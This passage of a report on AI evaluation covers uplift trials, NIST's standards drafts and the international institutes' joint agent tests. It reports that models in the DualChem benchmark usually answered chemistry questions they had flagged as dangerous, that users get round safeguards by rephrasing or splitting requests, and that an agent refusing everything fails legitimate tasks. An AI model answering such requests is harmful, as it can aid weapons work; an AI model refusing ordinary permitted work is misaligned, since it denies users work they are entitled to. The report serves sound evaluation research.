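The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report worst outcomes as well as averages, and they want claims about agents to specify whether a person supervises them or they work alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough with supervision but not without it. Aviation regulators go further and set reliability targets based on how serious a failure would be. Someone would have to choose similar targets for each use of AI agents, and measurement alone can't determine how many wrong refunds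 a company or its customers should accept.

### What people can do with a model

Many of the most serious concerns about AI involve what people might do with it, for example in chemistry or biology, but the easiest thing to measure is what a model knows. DualChem, a benchmark that Scale published in October 2026 under a partnership with NIST's AI center, has 600 expert-written questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the data private.

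Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%, according to figures the company gave FedScoop. The models' ratings of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model flagged a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. Researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

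The results on refusals are useful because they measure the models' own behavior. Uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, is harder to infer. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but a question-and-answer benchmark doesn't test novices. A novice may not know what to ask, may fail to notice a wrong answer, or may lack the practical skill to use a right one. Some of the information may also be easy to find with a search engine, in which case the model adds little. But a model with a mediocre score could still help someone who asks follow-up questions and checks the answers.

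A randomized trial measures uplift more directly. Researchers recruit people with a similar background and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same time and ordinary internet access, but only one may use the AI system. Graders who don't know which group a person was in then judge the results against criteria set in advance. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in success is good evidence that the AI system had an effect.

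Trials that compare people working with and without AI need many participants. In an invented example with 100 people in each group, 20 succeed without AI and 30 with it, an uplift of 10 percentage points, or 1.5 times as many successes. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the result is consistent with the system making no difference or more than doubling the success rate. Researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%.

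If a task is so hard that AI access raises the success rate only from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 participants in each group to detect the difference. A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety. This seriously limits studies of catastrophic risk, where the main worry may be a few people who succeed at something very difficult. Researchers can get more data by using easier tasks or scoring partial progress, but then they have to show that progress on the easier task predicts success on the hard one.

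Uplift studies also have problems with their participants and the models they use. Paid volunteers may be less persistent than a real attacker, people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and the developer may update the model partway through. By the time researchers publish, newer models may be far more capable. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found methodological difficulties from start to finish. They describe emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions. SPIRIT and CONSORT, two checklists already used in medical research, would also help researchers describe a trial's plan and report its results.

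According to NIST's updates page, its draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Keller and colleagues had earlier asked for reproducible ways to measure such effects, including whether AI improves people's ability to do realistic biology lab work. They also noted that many AI evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline, which the group without AI provides in an uplift study.

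How well safeguards work is even harder to measure. Counting refusals isn't enough, because a user may rephrase a request, split it into harmless-looking parts or switch to another model. Researchers could add a third group to an uplift trial, to compare people who have no AI, a model without safeguards or the same model with safeguards. But they can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills. A well-designed safeguard should let people do the harmless task, so the trial would show little or no effect from the safeguard even if it would have stopped the dangerous task.

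## What have NIST, the AI institutes and the standards bodies agreed so far?

By December 2026, an international network of government AI institutes had agreed on general principles for testing AI and written a guide to one common kind of test. Its members had not agreed on which tests to run or what score is good enough. NIST had started on a proposal for an international testing standard, but planned to leave specific test methods out of it.

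### The path to a formal standard

A test method usually appears first in research. NIST or another institute may then recommend the method in a voluntary guideline, which it can issue on its own authority. A formal standard needs consensus in a standards body, which can be slow to reach.

In March 2025 NIST added a step before the formal process, the zero draft, which is a preliminary text that NIST writes with public input and offers to a standards body as a starting point. NIST was responding to two complaints that are hard to address together: AI needs standards quickly, and those standards need expertise from many people who don't normally help write them. For each subject, NIST publishes an outline, writes a full draft, revises it after comments and then submits it.

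The pilot covers public documentation of models and datasets, and TEVV. NIST published a full draft on documentation in July 2026. By 30 July 2026, it had published only an outline on TEVV, although the deadline for comments on that outline had passed more than ten months earlier. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of 2026 NIST slides by Dunietz, describes the agency as still working to turn its outlines and the feedback into concrete text.

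A finished TEVV draft would go to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI. INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft as a project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. NIST's *Outline* (2025) says that NIST would then have no more influence over the text than a typical contributor.

| Kind of document | Product | State |
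|---|---|---|
| Research report | NIST AI 800-3, on statistical models for test results | Published February 2026 |
| Voluntary guideline | NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft, comments closed March 2026 |
| Voluntary guideline | NIST AI 200-2, on designing an assessment | Draft, comments closed October 2026 |
| Voluntary guideline | NIST SP 2400-801, on uplift | Draft, comments open until February 2027 |
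| Voluntary guideline | The international network's guide to automated evaluation | Completed July 2026 |
| Zero draft | Documentation of models and datasets | Full draft, July 2026 |
| Zero draft | TEVV | Outline only at the end of July 2026 |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI work | Published |
| Formal standard | ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, on general concepts of software testing | Published |

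NIST modeled the structure of its outline on the two published standards, but neither contains a test of how an AI system behaves. SC 42 has a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, and NIST wants its text to fit with such work. The 2024 plan also cited ISO/IEC TS 17847, a then unfinished document on verification and validation analysis of AI systems. "TS" stands for technical specification, a form that ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development.

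### What the network's members agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The UK coordinates it for 2026. China is not a member, so the Network's agreements are narrower than those in ISO, where China takes part.

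Members met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute published the results the following February, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they develop or run it;
- report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
- measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the purpose;
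- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make test conditions realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes this consensus as "preliminary". Few evaluators would object to any of the eight points, which probably made agreement easier. Two teams could follow all eight and still produce results that can't be compared, because the points don't specify which benchmark to use or how many times to run it. Following them would still change common practice, since most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed had no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

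The San Diego discussions left five questions open. One was whether evaluators should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. The others were what to do first when money and time are short, how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.

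UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that individual members have since published to three of these questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for being as open as possible while withholding material such as datasets on chemical weapons and methods for getting around safeguards. France's recommended asking first which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

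### The July 2026 guide

The Network completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators (organizations that test other people's models) and is more specific than the San Diego list.

One of the Network's most detailed instructions is to split a benchmark so that evaluators don't adjust prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

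Dividing the questions makes the final score less precise. A score of 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points on 500 questions, but between ±6 and ±8 points if the evaluator keeps only 100 to 150 of them for the final test. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to tune on questions from another source.

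The Network also wants evaluators to keep complete logs and to record the exact model version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all settings. The serving company matters because the same model can perform differently when served by different companies, for example if one has compressed it to save money. To catch this, evaluators should compare their results on the exploratory questions with the developer's published scores. This check is weak with only five questions, because a properly working model with an 80% success rate will get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

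The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. The Network left out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also left out red-teaming, agents, expert-level work, uplift, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Some of the guide's practices apply to agents too, and the Network plans to focus on agents next. For a buyer, the missing advice on interpretation may matter most. An evaluator who follows every step can report a score of 80%, give or take 6 points, but still has no agreed way to decide whether that is good enough for a hospital or a bank.

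### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint testing exercises. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, in November 2024, as a proof of concept led by the US, UK and Singapore institutes. Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, lists the need for matching methods among the first exercise's results. The second covered ten languages and had problems with imperfect translations and subjective grading.

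The third tested AI agents, and all ten members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F in the report, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) and Intercode (79 tasks).

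The three institutes started from a shared setup, with 10 attempts per task, the same tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each then changed some settings, usually one at a time.

| What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect, with Cybench much harder for both models |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Higher values hurt model E but not model F |
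| Extra instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Raising the limit to 5 million tokens | Almost no gain for model E on Cybench |

Seah and colleagues think the models reacted differently to temperature because of two other settings, which limit how many unlikely words a model can choose from. Model F had strict limits and model E had almost none. The institutes did not test this explanation separately. If it is right, another team would need to know these settings, as well as the temperature, to repeat a result.

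Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped, so the model was probably spending its tokens on approaches that didn't work. The institutes also found that uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off. The agents' results still varied between attempts, and on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

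To separate these effects, the institutes used a statistical model from the same broad family as the one in NIST AI 800-3. Their model has terms for the task, the AI model and the settings, but none for the institute that ran the test, so it can't show how far apart two institutes' scores would be if they followed the same instructions. That comparison is the most direct test of reproducibility.

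The other part of the exercise, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. It showed how hard it can be to define a pass. If a user asks an agent to find a fake passport, the agent passes by refusing. If a user asks it to post some tweets from a file and one of them contains a password, an agent that refuses fails, because it could have left the password out or asked what to do. An agent that refused everything would therefore pass every task of the first kind and fail every task of the second. Seah and colleagues concluded that separate pass rates for each kind of situation may be more meaningful than a single overall rate.

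Members had different roles in these exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's documented role in all three and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's researchers wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Adan and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests by itself. Because the roles differed, agreement among ten members is weaker evidence than ten independent repetitions would be. Checking someone else's result requires computing power and access to the model as well as a good description of the method.

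### NIST's two frameworks

In its outline for the TEVV standard, NIST first tries to define the terms. Evaluation is the broad term for judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure.

Suppose a company orders a help-desk chatbot that must answer within two seconds in three languages. The supplier can verify both requirements. If the company then finds that the chatbot's answers are fast and fluent but don't solve customers' problems, the product has passed verification but failed validation. The supplier may have had no way to find this out. NIST notes that developers often know the model well but not how people will use it, while users often know how they will use it but don't know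 the model well.

NIST does not plan to prescribe particular methods in the standard, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. Existing methods would go in an appendix. The standard could therefore help a company plan its tests, but it would not supply the agreed test that a performance-based standard needs, such as a test of how often a chatbot leaks customer data.

NIST's other framework, NIST AI 200-2, is further along. The agency released a draft in August 2026 and introduced it in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). An organization uses the framework to design its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and each Block relates to something the organization wants to measure.

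Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. An invented example, a city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits, shows how they could work:

1. *Articulate and organize.* The city decides that its main concern is wrong advice about who qualifies.
2. *Define and construct.* It defines wrong advice, collects 300 past questions with answers that its staff have checked, and plans a trial with caseworkers.
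3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the questions and the trial.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* The chatbot is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time for people with irregular incomes. The city sends those people to a caseworker instead.

A public benchmark would probably have missed the problem with irregular incomes. But the city had to know what to worry about and have staff who could check 300 answers.

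NIST proposed definitions of the basic terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation in the outline. A year later, its definitions were still open for discussion, and NIST asked for comments on them in this draft too.

### Should standards come early?

The premature standards that NIST warned about in 2024 could do harm by keeping a test in use after it has stopped being informative. If a standards committee had chosen ARC-AGI-3 as the official measure of reasoning in March 2026, it might well have still been drafting the standard when a model got full marks in November.

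Delay also causes problems. A buyer with reports from three vendors, each using a different benchmark and setup, can't tell which product is best. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show validity and reproducibility, according to the Network's guide. Without an agreed way to show them, developers and officials can reasonably disagree about whether an evaluation meets the requirement.

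One way around this is to standardize the procedure and the report but not the questions. NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guide already take this approach, though neither is a formal standard. Evaluators could then replace an old benchmark without rewriting the standard, and readers would at least know how each team got its score. But in the joint cybersecurity test, the choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the institutes varied, so two teams could follow the same procedure on different benchmarks and get very different scores for the same model. A shared report format would show the difference in benchmarks but wouldn't correct for it.

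Marks, a risk consultant, prefers to let each organization build its own assessment and warns against standardizing the process. In his experience with cybersecurity reviews, organizations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. His objection applies equally to standard procedures and standard questions, since a company can fill in every field of a report template and still have run the wrong test.

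Custom assessments make comparison harder, mainly between organizations. The city in the example could fairly compare three chatbots by running its 300 questions on each, but it could not compare its results with another city's. A national regulator could make little use of either city's results. Small organizations may also lack the staff to design a good assessment and would then have to rely on the vendor's.

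Custom assessments therefore suit decisions that stay within one organization. Results shared between organizations need a common procedure and report, and a fair ranking of products also needs common questions. An organization can design its own test and report it in a standard form, so that others can judge whether the result applies to them. Marks's worry about box-ticking is a good reason to keep that form short, but buyers need to know what a vendor tested before they can ask whether it was the right thing to test.

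### How to tell whether a standard has helped

Evidence on what standards achieve would make this dispute easier to settle. In a 2026 report for NIST, the economist Julia Lane considers how to identify and measure the impact of AI standards before, during and after their development. NIST hopes that standards will bring benefits such as common concepts and terms, which make it easier for different evaluation methods to work together.

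To measure the effect of a standard on AI testing, several laboratories could test the same model for the same purpose before adopting it, each in its usual way, and record how much their results differed. They would repeat the exercise with new models after adopting the standard. If their results moved closer together, and those of similar laboratories that hadn't adopted it did not, the standard would probably be the cause. Counting the companies that adopt a standard is easier but shows only that they use it. The laboratories would also need to check their results against what happens in real use, since a standard could bring them all closer to the same wrong answer.

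During development, NIST could check whether the zero drafts are speeding up standards work and bringing in more people, as intended. It could compare the time from proposal to publication with that of similar ISO/IEC projects, and count how many contributors had never worked on a standard before. The comparison should include the time NIST spends on the draft itself, because a draft that takes two years to write and saves the committee one year makes the whole process longer.
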